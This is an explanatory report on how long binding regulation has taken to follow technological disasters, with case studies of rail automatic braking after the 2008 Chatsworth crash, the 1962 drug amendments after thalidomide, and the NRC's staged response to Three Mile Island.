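# Time from disaster to binding regulation in past technology crises

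## How the time from disaster to rule is measured

Governments often write new safety laws after a technological disaster, such as a train collision, a drug that injures patients, a reactor accident, or the failure of a large bank. The regulatory lag is the time from the disaster to a later legal date, such as the passage of a statute or the day the last company has to comply. In past cases it has ranged from days to decades, partly because industries and governments differ and partly because the lag is measured using different dates. The lag matters for artificial intelligence because a rule that takes several years to write may take effect after developers have replaced the systems that prompted it.

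On 12 September 2008 a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the engineer had been texting. Thirty-four days after the crash, President George W. Bush signed a statute that ordered railroads to install positive train control (PTC), which brakes a train automatically when its driver fails to. On 29 December 2020, 4,491 days after the crash, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was in operation on all 57,536 route miles that required it. The safety board had made its first recommendation on the subject half a century before that announcement, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chair DeFazio Statement on Railroads Meeting Deadline for Full PTC Implementation* (2020). There are therefore at least three defensible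 measures of the time to regulation in this case, which are five weeks from crash to statute, twelve years from crash to full operation, and fifty years from first recommendation to full operation.

### The dates

A lag means something only if both of its ends have names. These are the dates that matter most.

| Date | What it marks |
| --- | --- |
| Triggering event | The accident, discovery or failure that starts the count |
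| Recognition date | The day the public or the authorities learned of the harm |
| Emergency order | The day an agency issues a binding instruction under powers it already holds, without the usual consultation |
| Enactment | The day a statute becomes law |
| Final rule | The day an agency publishes the detailed regulation, after consultation |
| First compliance date | The day the earliest requirement takes hold |
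| Full compliance date | The day the last regulated party must meet the requirement |

The two compliance dates are legal deadlines, and companies may comply before or after them. The railroads finished two days early, but Congress had already extended their deadline once from the end of 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

For a train crash, the triggering event and the recognition date are the same day. Slow harms are harder to date. *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black, 2014) studies five catastrophes that regulatory failures helped to cause, including examples of both kinds. The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England happened early on a Sunday morning in 2005. In New Zealand's "leaky buildings" case, poor building practices from the mid-to-late 1990s into the early 2000s left homeowners with losses that some estimates put as high as NZ$11.3 billion.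 Those losses emerged one by one, and people only later recognised a pattern. Anyone measuring the lag from a slow harm has to choose which complaint or report counts as recognition, and that choice can change the result by years.

### What counts as binding

A binding rule is a legal duty enforced by a penalty, a licence condition or a court order. Company pledges and agency advice do not count, even if they are effective. Regulations issued by US agencies qualify. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) cites *United States v. Grimaud*, a 1911 Supreme Court decision under which Congress may let an agency "fill up the details" of a statute and may punish breaches of the resulting rules with fines or prison.

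The distinction between binding rules and other responses matters because behaviour can change well before the law does. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, gives an example. Investigators had linked diacetyl, a flavouring in microwave popcorn, to severe and irreversible lung disease among factory workers. In 2006 petitioners urged the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplaces, to issue an emergency standard. Manufacturers improved their ventilation, used less diacetyl or switched ingredients. OSHA published guidance but had still not proposed a rule by 2012, so the time to binding regulation was still increasing even though workers were presumably safer.

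Regulators can also respond to a disaster by enforcing existing law, which a count of new rules leaves out. Employers in the United States already have a general legal duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and OSHA used that duty against Walmart after a holiday crowd trampled a worker to death in 2008.

### How a US agency makes a rule

An agency cannot issue a binding rule until Congress gives it the power by statute. Some statutes require a rule ("shall") and others only allow one ("may"). An essay in The Regulatory Review covers laws that gave new rulemaking powers to the Interior Department, which manages federal land and wildlife. The median wait for a draft rule was just over a year under the narrower mandates, which required a rule, and many years under the broader ones. Fewer than a fifth of the broader mandates had produced a draft after two years.

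Agency staff then draft the rule, mostly out of public view. They gather evidence, choose among options and write the analyses that statutes and presidential orders require. OSHA's burden is unusually heavy. Since a 1980 Supreme Court decision on benzene, it has had to show that a hazard poses a "significant risk" to workers under existing limits. It must also show, industry by industry, that the new standard is technically feasible and that employers can afford it. Its staff generally visit workplaces only where the employer agrees. Designing a survey and getting it cleared takes at least a year, and officials told GAO that a compulsory panel of small businesses adds about eight months.

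The draft then goes to the White House. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, reviews significant drafts before the proposal and again before the final rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* explains. An executive order of 1993 generally gives it 90 days after each formal submission. The review has teeth: GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) followed twelve rules through it and found that ten came out changed, five of them in the text of the regulation itself. (Independent commissions such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, did not go through this review in the years GAO studied.)

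After that the agency publishes its proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and accepts comments from anyone. It considers the comments, revises the draft, and publishes the final rule with its reasons. Congress set up this process, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after it is published, according to the Potomac Institute's *Time Line of the Regulatory Process*.

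Opponents can then sue. For most agencies, a court will strike down a rule it finds "arbitrary" or "capricious", but OSHA has to meet the stricter test of "substantial evidence" on the whole record. Since 1996 Congress has also had a special procedure for cancelling a rule by resolution. A lag measured only to publication may therefore include a rule that a court or Congress later cancelled.

The 1946 act lets an agency skip the comment stage for "good cause", meaning that ordinary notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency has to state that finding and its reasons in the rule, and a court can reject them. A separate finding of good cause also lets the agency drop the 30-day wait. After a disaster, the good-cause exception can save months or years, provided the agency already has authority over the subject.

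Some agencies have their own emergency powers, with different tests, and these can be harder to use than they look. OSHA may issue an emergency standard that binds at once if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary, but it must replace the standard with a permanent one within six months. It issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or struck down five of them, at least in part. One of the five was a 1983 limit on asbestos. OSHA estimated that the limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths from six months of exposure, but the court thought the estimate too uncertain. OSHA issued no more emergency standards in the nearly three decades between that ruling and GAO's audit.

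### How long ordinary rules take

Judging whether a rule came quickly after a disaster requires a baseline. For workplace safety, GAO examined all 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010 and found that they took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months, from the first public sign of work to the final rule. The range was 15 months to 19 years. On average, 39 of the 93 months came after the proposal, so more than half the time passed before the public saw a draft.

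The slowest standard, on construction scaffolds, took OSHA from July 1977 to August 1996. The fastest set exposure limits for hundreds of air contaminants at once, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1992. A rule on ergonomic injuries went from proposal to publication in under a year, after OSHA assigned nearly 50 full-time standards staff to it instead of the usual five or so, but Congress cancelled it. This is a small sample, but it is a reason to be wary of treating speed as success.

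Standards seemed to be finished faster when Congress or the courts set a timetable. Nine of the 58 standards had one, and those took 55 months on average. The timetables may not explain all of the difference, because Congress had also excused at least three of the nine from some procedural steps.

These figures also understate how long OSHA takes to regulate a hazard, for two reasons. They cover only finished standards, so they leave out the silica dust rule, which had been in progress since 1997 and was still incomplete when GAO reported. They also count from when OSHA announced that it was working on a rule, which may be long after the hazard was known. On GAO's timeline, for example, the 1987 benzene standard took 4.2 years, but it took seven if counted from the 1980 court decision that voided the previous attempt.

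Other agencies move faster, though not uniformly. In its 2009 study, GAO examined 16 major or otherwise significant rules from four agencies and found an average of just over four years from start to final rule. The SEC averaged just over one year, the Department of Transportation just over three, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) five and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seven. The fastest was an SEC rule on electronic shareholder forums, which took eight months, and the slowest was an FDA rule on the labelling of prescription drugs for physicians, which took nearly fourteen years. The FDA published the proposed and final versions of another rule, on ozone-depleting substances, on the same day, eleven months after the rulemaking began. These averages are rough, because 16 rules can't represent the whole government and the agencies estimated the start dates.

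Many scholars of administrative law blame procedure for slow rulemaking. They argue that from the mid-1970s courts, presidents and Congress placed so many demands on agencies that rulemaking seized up, a problem they call "ossification". Yackee and Yackee tested this claim on Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990. Before 1976 the department finalised about 90 percent of its rules within a year of proposing them. Afterwards it finalised about 65 percent within a year and took roughly two years to reach 90 percent. But it also issued over 50 percent more rules than before and abandoned proposals no more often, and fewer than one rule in a hundred took five years.

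The Yackees' earlier study of all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, largely disconfirmed the ossification thesis too. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a 1992 analysis of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* argues that the case for ossification relies on anecdotes about a few very slow rules, and that broader data show it is "hardly a government-wide problem".

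In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012) objects partly to how delay is measured. Pierce argues that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets in statutes, and that they are plainly too slow by that measure.

Both sides can be right because they are mostly looking at different rules. Interior's output included many routine rules about parks and wildlife refuges, and the Yackees started their count at the proposal, which, as they acknowledge, leaves out the stage where OSHA spent most of its time. Even within Interior, contentious rules took longer. After 1974, the Fish and Wildlife Service finalised nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but a bit less than 60 percent of those under the Endangered Species Act. A rule that follows a disaster usually imposes costly technical duties on an industry with the lawyers to contest it, so the GAO figures are the better comparison.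 By that standard, a final rule within two years of a disaster is quick, and one that takes five is ordinary.

### Why a disaster starts the process

Those durations start when an agency has decided to act. Why an agency acts on a particular hazard in a particular year is a question about political attention.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the standard account of how disasters affect policy in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and to officials at about the same time. Officials therefore have no time to settle on a reassuring description, and groups that had been losing the argument get a fresh hearing. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and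 found that the effect varied, depending a lot on whether organised groups were ready to make use of the event. Coal mining is one case in which a disaster led to regulation. An explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners in 1968, and Congress passed a mine safety act the next year, partly in response. The Bureau of Mines, which had typically proposed three or four rules a year, proposed 11 in 1970 and 21 in 1971. Yackee and Yackee think the act is the most likely reason for the increase.

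John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why the same sort of shock can produce a law in one year and nothing in another. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently. Problems come and go as events and statistics draw attention to them. Specialists work on solutions for years, often with no particular crisis in mind. Politics shifts with elections, public mood and lobbying. Occasionally the three meet and open a "policy window", when advocates who have a proposal ready can attach it to the current problem. The window soon closes, as attention moves on or officials feel they have dealt with the matter. Automatic braking fits this pattern well, since the recommendation for it was already decades old when the Chatsworth crash happened. However, a window usually produces a statute, and the agency writes the detailed rule and the industry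 pays for it over the following years, when far fewer people are paying attention.

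## Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

President John F. Kennedy signed the 1962 drug amendments 87 days after a newspaper story about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad. But in 2026, the Food and Drug Administration was still applying one part of the law to older drugs.

### A bill about prices

The law began as an attempt to make medicines cheaper by increasing competition. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the pharmaceutical industry. According to Wilkening (2021), 22 companies dominated a market of about 1,300 drug makers, and many antibiotics from different manufacturers had cost the same $5.10 for sixteen tablets for almost a decade. Kefauver's most controversial proposal was a change to drug patents.

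The hearings came to cover drug effectiveness by accident. A former drug company executive complained about misleading advertisements and added that some of the products didn't work, according to FDA historian John Swann in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* (2012). Selling ineffective drugs was mostly legal. The 1938 law then in force required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but did not explicitly require that it be effective.

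Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 that included tighter FDA control over drug testing. The drug industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some members of Kefauver's own party opposed it. The White House didn't support it at first.

### Kelsey's refusal and the Post story

By the end of the 1950s the sleeping pill thalidomide was on sale in more than 40 countries, and some doctors recommended it for morning sickness. Its American licensee, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to the FDA on 12 September 1960 for approval to sell the drug. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Kelsey recalled in an oral history for the FDA that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy first case.

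Under the 1938 law, a drug was approved automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Kelsey and two colleagues objected, and kept objecting as Merrell resubmitted its application. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports in the application read like testimonials. Early in 1961 she came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked thalidomide to painful nerve damage, and she asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She knew of no birth defects, but she reasoned that a drug that could injure an adult after a few months might also injure a fetus exposed for as long. Merrell kept pressing for approval, partly because sedatives sold best at Christmas.

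In Germany, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to a wave of babies with stunted or missing limbs. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that Lenz warned the manufacturer, Chemie Grünenthal, on 15 November 1961 and told a medical meeting five days later. Grünenthal took the drug off the German market on about 26 November, and Merrell passed the news to the FDA on 30 November.

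For months the American public heard very little. In December Merrell wrote to the thirty or forty doctors named in its application to tell them of the problem, and the FDA assumed that nobody else had the drug. Merrell withdrew the application on 8 March 1962. In April the FDA asked for a full list of recipients and learned that it included more than 1,000 doctors. Merrell had told many of them that approval was close and that they didn't need to worry much about records. It had given out more than 2.5 million tablets, which reached about 20,000 patients. The FDA eventually found 17 affected births in the United States and attributed about ten to Merrell's supposed trial and the rest to tablets obtained abroad.

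Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had examined affected children in Germany, described them to the FDA and to Congress that spring. The New York Times and the Associated Press ran a couple of reports, and then the press lost interest. So Kefauver's staff gave the story to Morton Mintz of the Washington Post. Mintz recalled in Nieman Reports that the tip came from an aide and that the senator had been fighting "a long, losing battle" for stronger drug law. The article ran on 15 July 1962 under the headline "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market". *Morton Mintz, NF ’64* reprints the headline and opening paragraphs.

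National and international coverage followed at once. In August Kennedy warned Americans at a press conference that they might have thalidomide in their medicine cabinets. Kelsey recalled that five or six years of fighting over drug legislation "suddenly melted away". Both houses passed the bill unanimously in early October, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

### 318 days or 87

The amendments were enacted about 318 days after the German withdrawal and 87 days after the Post story. FDA officials knew on 30 November 1961 that thalidomide might cause birth defects, but most Americans did not hear about it for another 227 days. Nearly three quarters of the longer lag therefore passed before Congress faced much public pressure. The 87-day lag is the better measure of how fast Congress can act under pressure, while the 318-day lag measures how long the country went without new protection.

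The shorter figure needs some care because the bill's sponsor, Kefauver, helped choose the starting date. The episode was also not quite a focusing event in Birkland's sense, since officials learned of the harm months before the public did, and Kefauver's staff released the story when the bill needed support. The law took about three years if the count starts with the 1959 hearings.

### What the waiting bill contributed

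Because the bill already existed, Congress could use the public alarm without first deciding what a drug law should contain. The bill still changed a good deal before it passed. Kefauver lost the price controls and most of the other pricing provisions, while the FDA drafted new clauses meant to prevent another thalidomide disaster, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). (Oren Harris of Arkansas was the chief sponsor in the House.) Time (1962) reported that few doctors or patients could work out what Congress had enacted, and quoted Kefauver as saying that few bills had "so varied a legislative history".

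The 1962 law would probably not have passed without thalidomide, according to the introduction to an oral history at the National Library of Medicine. The Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* agrees, but points out that the FDA had used the 1938 law to keep thalidomide off the market. The 1938 law did block sales, but Merrell was still able to supply over a thousand doctors in a trial without the FDA's knowledge, and a drug was approved automatically if the FDA missed its deadline. Thalidomide was a good argument for fixing both problems. It was a weaker argument for the 1962 law's largest change, requiring proof of efficacy, because people objected to thalidomide's harms and not to how well it worked as a sedative. The efficacy requirement came out of the hearings, and the scandal got it through Congress.

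The 1938 law has a similar history. In October 1937 an American company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a drug useful against infections. The company had tested it for taste and colour but not for safety. The solvent, a chemical relative of antifreeze called diethylene glycol, killed more than 100 people. The maker's only offence was using the word "elixir", which the law reserved for preparations containing ethanol, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Bills to replace the drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress since 1933. President Franklin D. Roosevelt signed the new Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, according to OncoZine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation*.

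The lag for the elixir was eight to nine months, and its starting point is much less open to argument because reports of deaths arrived within days of the product going on sale. The thalidomide lag was slightly longer than the elixir's by the longer count and about a third as long by the shorter one. Both laws had been in preparation for years, and their supporters had failed to pass them before the disasters.

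### What the law required

The *Drug Amendments of 1962*, usually called the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, changed three things that matter most here.

A manufacturer now had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug had the effect claimed on its label. The statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts, so testimonials like those Merrell had submitted were no longer enough.

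Companies now needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, whereas before they could sell it if the agency did not object. The FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, unless the two agreed to extend that period.

The law also gave the government more control over experiments on people. The government could demand the results of animal tests before a trial began, signed commitments from the doctors involved, and records of what happened. Doctors had to obtain patients' consent, with a wide exception for cases where they judged that this was not feasible or was against the patient's interests.

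Other provisions covered factory inspections, manufacturing standards and advertising. The law also gave the head of the FDA's parent department the power to suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug posed an "imminent hazard" to public health.

Critics said the efficacy requirement would raise prices and hold back new medicines. Tantibanchachai reports that approvals of new single drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the law to 15.7 in the following decade. The fall does not show how many useful drugs patients lost, because the law was partly meant to keep ineffective drugs off the market.

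### The first regulations

Most of the drug-safety provisions took effect on the day of signing or on 1 May 1963, but several needed detailed regulations. The FDA moved fastest on drug trials. It was already revising its rules on 29 October 1962, when The Harvard Crimson's *Testing Drugs* (1962) welcomed a promise that they would not hinder qualified researchers. It announced the final version on 5 January 1963, and the rules took effect on 7 February. That was 120 days after the signing and 207 days after the Post story. (Tantibanchachai gives 7 February as the date the Act itself took effect, but the statute set its own dates.)

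The FDA's older powers may explain some of this speed. The 1938 law already allowed regulations on experimental drugs, and the new clauses on trials did not come into force until May 1963, so for the first few months the FDA was presumably relying at least partly on the 1938 law.

Before these rules, a company could start testing a drug on people without telling the FDA. The rules required it to notify the agency, base the trial on adequate animal studies, use qualified investigators and report as the work went on. The FDA could stop a trial if the drug appeared unsafe or ineffective. The agency had softened the draft after complaints, for example by letting doctors withhold patients' names from inspectors in most cases and letting companies enrol a new investigator by telephone if a life depended on it. An industry spokesman still called the paperwork "enormous", according to an Associated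 Press report in The Michigan Daily (1963).

The FDA next proposed rules on manufacturing and other subjects in the *Federal Register* of 14 February 1963, and it published final versions on 20 June, 126 days later. Drug makers objected and obtained public hearings, but they withdrew nearly all their objections after the FDA changed some wording and explained how it would interpret the rest. The trade magazine C&EN (1963) reported that a year after enactment the two sides were still arguing about advertising claims for long-established drugs and about generic names on labels. Even so, the FDA finished these rules much faster than the ones GAO later examined, though it had fewer procedures to follow in 1963.

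### The drugs already on sale

About 4,000 drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone were still on the market. Congress gave their makers two years to show that the drugs were effective. From 10 October 1964, the FDA could withdraw a drug's approval if there was no substantial evidence that it worked.

The date passed with little result. In 1964 the FDA ordered manufacturers to report on how they were marketing their approved drugs. The companies didn't comply, and their trade association challenged the order in a case that was still open in September 1970. Serious work began only in 1966, when James Goddard became the agency's commissioner and hired the National Academy of Sciences to judge the evidence. That July the FDA gave companies 60 days to send in their best data, but it repeatedly extended the deadline, eventually to 1 July 1967.

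The National Academy of Sciences recruited 180 specialists and divided them into thirty panels. According to the academy's *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council*, the panels judged each claim for each drug separately, using the manufacturers' submissions, further evidence requested from the companies, the FDA's files and the medical literature. They reviewed about 3,400 formulations and 16,000 approved uses, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. Only 12 percent of the drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed.

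The panels delivered their last report in April 1969, but the FDA was slow to act on their findings. It evaluated each report before releasing it. Manufacturers had another 12 months to find better evidence for a drug the FDA rated "probably effective", six months for one rated "possibly effective", and 30 days for one that lacked substantial evidence. Sales continued in the meantime. In some cases the FDA left a drug on the market even after the manufacturer had let the deadline for requesting a hearing pass.

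The American Public Health Association sued, and in 1970 the FDA's commissioner told the court that the agency expected to publish all its findings by July 1971. In February 1972 it still had 814 of the 2,824 reports to evaluate. The federal district court in Washington ruled for the association in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972), nearly ten years after Kennedy signed the law. Judge Bryant wrote that Congress had already considered how much time manufacturers needed, and that the FDA's procedures extended the grace period "far beyond that envisioned by the statute". He held that the court should set a deadline for the whole review and that the FDA had no good reason to withhold the remaining reports.

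Manufacturers could also try to avoid the efficacy requirement through a clause that exempted some older drugs. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court limited the exemption to drugs that had never been subject to the FDA's approval system for new drugs.

By 1984, 22 years after enactment, the FDA had completed 98 percent of the programme and had found about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 to be ineffective. The rest has taken decades more. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on a group of hormone tablets dated 27 May 2026, in a case whose original docket number dates from 1976. Five proceedings are still open, including one on amphetamines, and the FDA's policy is to let drugs under review stay on the market until it decides.

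## Three Mile Island and the staged changes to US reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American power reactors, sent its first instructions four days after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It already had power over every reactor's licence, so unlike the reformers of drug law in 1962, it did not have to wait for Congress. But ten years later, utilities had still not made all the changes the NRC had asked for.

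### The accident

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but pressure in its cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. They also had no gauge for the water level over the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank. They cut back the emergency cooling water because the tank seemed about to overfill. The core overheated and partly melted.

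According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the roughly two million people in the area received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray, and the release had no detectable health effects. The accident was a focusing event mainly because it showed that greater harm was possible.

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had a malfunction that began in much the same way as the Three Mile Island accident. Babcock & Wilcox made both reactors. The NRC did not make the owner of Davis-Besse reassess the malfunction until after Three Mile Island. Counting from this first known sign of the problem, instead of from the accident, makes the lag eighteen months longer.

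### Bulletins and a shutdown

The NRC issued the first instructions in *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979), a bulletin dated 1 April. Utilities with operating Babcock & Wilcox reactors had ten days to check the positions of safety valves, look for similar events in their own records, make sure that operators would not override automatic safety systems without good cause, and report back. The NRC acknowledged in the bulletin that it did not yet know the exact causes of the accident. It sent the bulletin to every other plant for information only.

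By 26 July the NRC had issued nine bulletins, some of which covered reactors from other manufacturers. Its *Task II.K*, which later recorded what happened to each instruction, divides their contents into 28 parts. Most concerned procedures and training, which a plant can change quickly. For example, where backup feedwater pumps did not start automatically, the utility had to assign an operator to start them by hand and stay in constant contact with the control room. One of the few equipment changes was at Westinghouse reactors, where emergency cooling had started only if both the pressure and the water level in the pressuriser were low. Utilities reset the system so that low pressure alone would start the cooling, because the water level reading at Three Mile Island had been misleading.

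The NRC went further with the seven other licensed Babcock & Wilcox reactors. Four were running in late April, three at Oconee in South Carolina and one at Rancho Seco in California, and their owners agreed to shut them down in turn over the next few weeks. The other three were already shut down. The NRC then issued confirmatory orders, which made the owners' promises legally binding. Before restarting a reactor, its owner had to improve the backup feedwater system, analyse how the reactor would respond to small leaks, and put all its operators through a simulation of the accident.

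The NRC roughly estimated that this would take about a month. Rancho Seco was shut for about two months, since an NRC (2024) catalogue entry dates the order allowing it to restart to 27 June. The NRC's later record dates some of the work at all seven plants to July and the leak analysis to September. Those dates are hard to reconcile with Rancho Seco's June restart order, and may mark when the last of the seven finished. The NRC ordered that the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stay shut until after public hearings, and it did not restart until October 1985.

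The orders also show that the NRC made one change in stages. It wanted these reactors to shut down automatically as soon as they lost feedwater, without waiting for pressure to build up. In a bulletin of 21 April, it asked for a design and a schedule for a system built to the strict standard for safety equipment. In the meantime, it accepted a simpler version built to the standard for ordinary controls, which all seven plants had by July. The NRC was still clarifying the requirements for the permanent version in November 1980.

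### From a staff report to requirements

While the bulletins went out, an NRC task force was working out what all reactors should change. Its short-term report, NUREG-0578, appeared in July 1979 and recommended 20 licensing requirements and three new rules. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, held public meetings on the report in August. It supported all but four of the recommendations as they stood, suggested other ways to achieve the aims of those four, and warned that the schedule was too tight.

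In September the NRC turned most of the report into requirements in a letter to the utilities (NRC, 1979), which gave them 30 days to commit to the measures and to a timetable. The first group was due by January 1980 and the second by January 1981. The letter also included requirements that were not in the report, such as three kinds of instrument for following an accident and a vent for releasing trapped gas from the reactor's cooling system. One of the more contested requirements was a "shift technical advisor" with engineering training, who would be on site to help the operators understand an emergency. The NRC staff kept this requirement but said they would consider alternatives.

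This was much faster than notice-and-comment rulemaking, and it included some public discussion at the advisory committee's meetings. The NRC postponed the parts of the report that needed new rules. Two of them concerned hydrogen, which can build up and explode when a core overheats.

### Why the letters carried weight

The NRC's letters were not binding rules and, strictly speaking, neither were its bulletins. In the first bulletin, the NRC requested "certain actions", although it also wrote that results "shall be submitted". Both worked because the NRC could act against a reactor's licence. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it can amend, suspend or revoke a licence, and it can make an order effective immediately if public health or safety requires. It can also require a utility to answer in writing under oath to help it decide whether to take such a step.

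A utility that received the September letter therefore had good reason to make the commitment. The NRC could then make the commitment enforceable by confirming it in an order or by adding it to the licence or the plant's technical specifications, which are the operating limits attached to the licence. In March 1983, it issued orders to many plants confirming their schedules for unfinished work. The binding date for a change could thus fall years after the NRC first asked for it and differ between reactors.

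The NRC could withhold licences from reactors that did not yet have one, and after the accident it stopped issuing new licences and construction permits. President Jimmy Carter endorsed the pause on 7 December 1979 but asked the NRC to finish its work within six months, because the country needed new plants to reduce its dependence on foreign oil. The pause ended in steps, starting on 28 February 1980, when the commissioners approved a licence for the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee to load fuel and run tests at low power (NRC 1980). The North Anna 2 reactor in Virginia received a similar licence on 11 April, and the NRC approved its operating licence on 20 August, about ten weeks after Carter's limit.

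### The emergency-planning rule

Evacuation planning was harder to handle by letter, because much of the work fell to states and counties, which do not hold reactor licences. The NRC therefore wrote a rule. It published a proposal in December 1979 and hoped to finish in January 1980, which would have left almost no time to consider comments. In June 1980, six months after the proposal, Congress supported the effort with provisions on emergency planning in the NRC's authorisation act. The NRC published the final rule on 19 August 1980, 510 days after the accident.

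The rule made a reactor's licence depend on adequate emergency plans at the plant and in the surrounding area. It set an emergency zone of about ten miles around each reactor for direct exposure to radiation, and one of about fifty miles for contaminated food and water. Utilities also had to install sirens or other means of alerting people in the inner zone within about 15 minutes. The original deadline for these was July 1981, which the NRC later extended to February 1982. Even with the extension, this was quick compared with the rules that GAO examined. The NRC had the advantage of regulating a single industry with a few dozen owners, all of whom needed its permission to operate.

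| Date | Step | Time since the accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 April 1979 | First bulletin | 4 days |
| 26 July 1979 | Last of the nine bulletins | 120 days |
| September 1979 | Letter imposing the short-term measures | Under 6 months |
| 28 February 1980 | Approval of Sequoyah's low-power licence | 337 days |
| May 1980 | Action plan | About 14 months |
| 19 August 1980 | Final rule on emergency planning | 510 days |
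| November 1980 | List of approved requirements | About 20 months |
| December 1981 | First final rule on hydrogen | 32 months |

### The action plan

By late 1979 the NRC had recommendations from its own staff, from a presidential commission led by John Kemeny, and from several other investigations. It combined them in an action plan, NUREG-0660, which it issued in May 1980. The plan's 176 items covered subjects ranging from the number of operators on a shift to the choice of sites for new reactors.

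In February 1980, a working group of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's trade association, reported that companies feared the draft would dilute the safety work already under way with "a large mix of new items of lesser value." The group also expected the plan to delay the return to licensing (AIF 1980). Other critics complained that the NRC seemed to treat every task as equally important, and asked it to rank the tasks so that utilities could do the most useful ones first.

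The NRC did some of this selection in the final plan by setting priorities and dates, but it made the more important selection in November. NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980), known as NUREG-0737, lists only the items that the commissioners had approved for use at reactors. For each item, the NRC specified which plants it covered, when they had to submit documents and finish the work, and how the NRC would check it. The NRC issued this document as another letter to the utilities. From 1983, the staff ranked many of the remaining items by comparing the reduction in risk with the cost.

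The NRC's table of outcomes shows that nearly all the early measures on shift staffing, operating procedures and accident instruments became requirements through the November letter. Longer-term proposals fared worse. The NRC dropped seven of the plan's eleven proposals for more detailed rules on quality assurance, the checks on how a plant is designed, built and run. It closed its projects on siting policy and on a design standard for control rooms without issuing any new rule or guidance. It also closed five of the seven parts of an effort to set standards for how utilities managed their plants, again with no new requirement, and folded the other two into other items.

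### Two changes from letter to installation

The gas vents were one of the approved items. During the accident, steam and hydrogen collected at the top of the reactor vessel, where they could obstruct the cooling water, and operators had no direct way to release them. The September 1979 letter required vents that operators could open from the control room. Utilities had to submit designs by January 1980 and install the vents by January 1981.

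In the November 1980 letter, the NRC postponed the installation deadline to July 1982. It then put the requirement into a regulation, the hydrogen rule of December 1981, with a more flexible deadline. Each plant had to install its vents by the end of the first scheduled shutdown that began after 1 July 1982 and was long enough for the work. This was sensible because a reactor has to be shut down to fit new pipes, but it meant the last plants could finish well into 1983 or later. Counting from the accident, the NRC took less than six months to require the vents, almost three years to write the rule, and four years or more to get the vents into every plant.

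The emergency response facilities took longer to settle. At Three Mile Island, too many people had crowded into the control room, and officials outside had trouble finding out what was happening. The NRC wanted every plant to have a technical support centre near the control room, an assembly area for other staff, and a separate centre from which managers could deal with the authorities. Utilities quickly set up temporary versions, often in existing rooms. The permanent technical centres were due in January 1981, but the NRC did not publish its design criteria for the facilities until February 1981. It moved the deadline into 1982. In December 1982 it dropped the common deadline and asked each utility to propose its own schedule, which the NRC would later make binding. The centres depended on other projects, such as new computer displays and redesigned control panels, which were at different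 stages at different plants.

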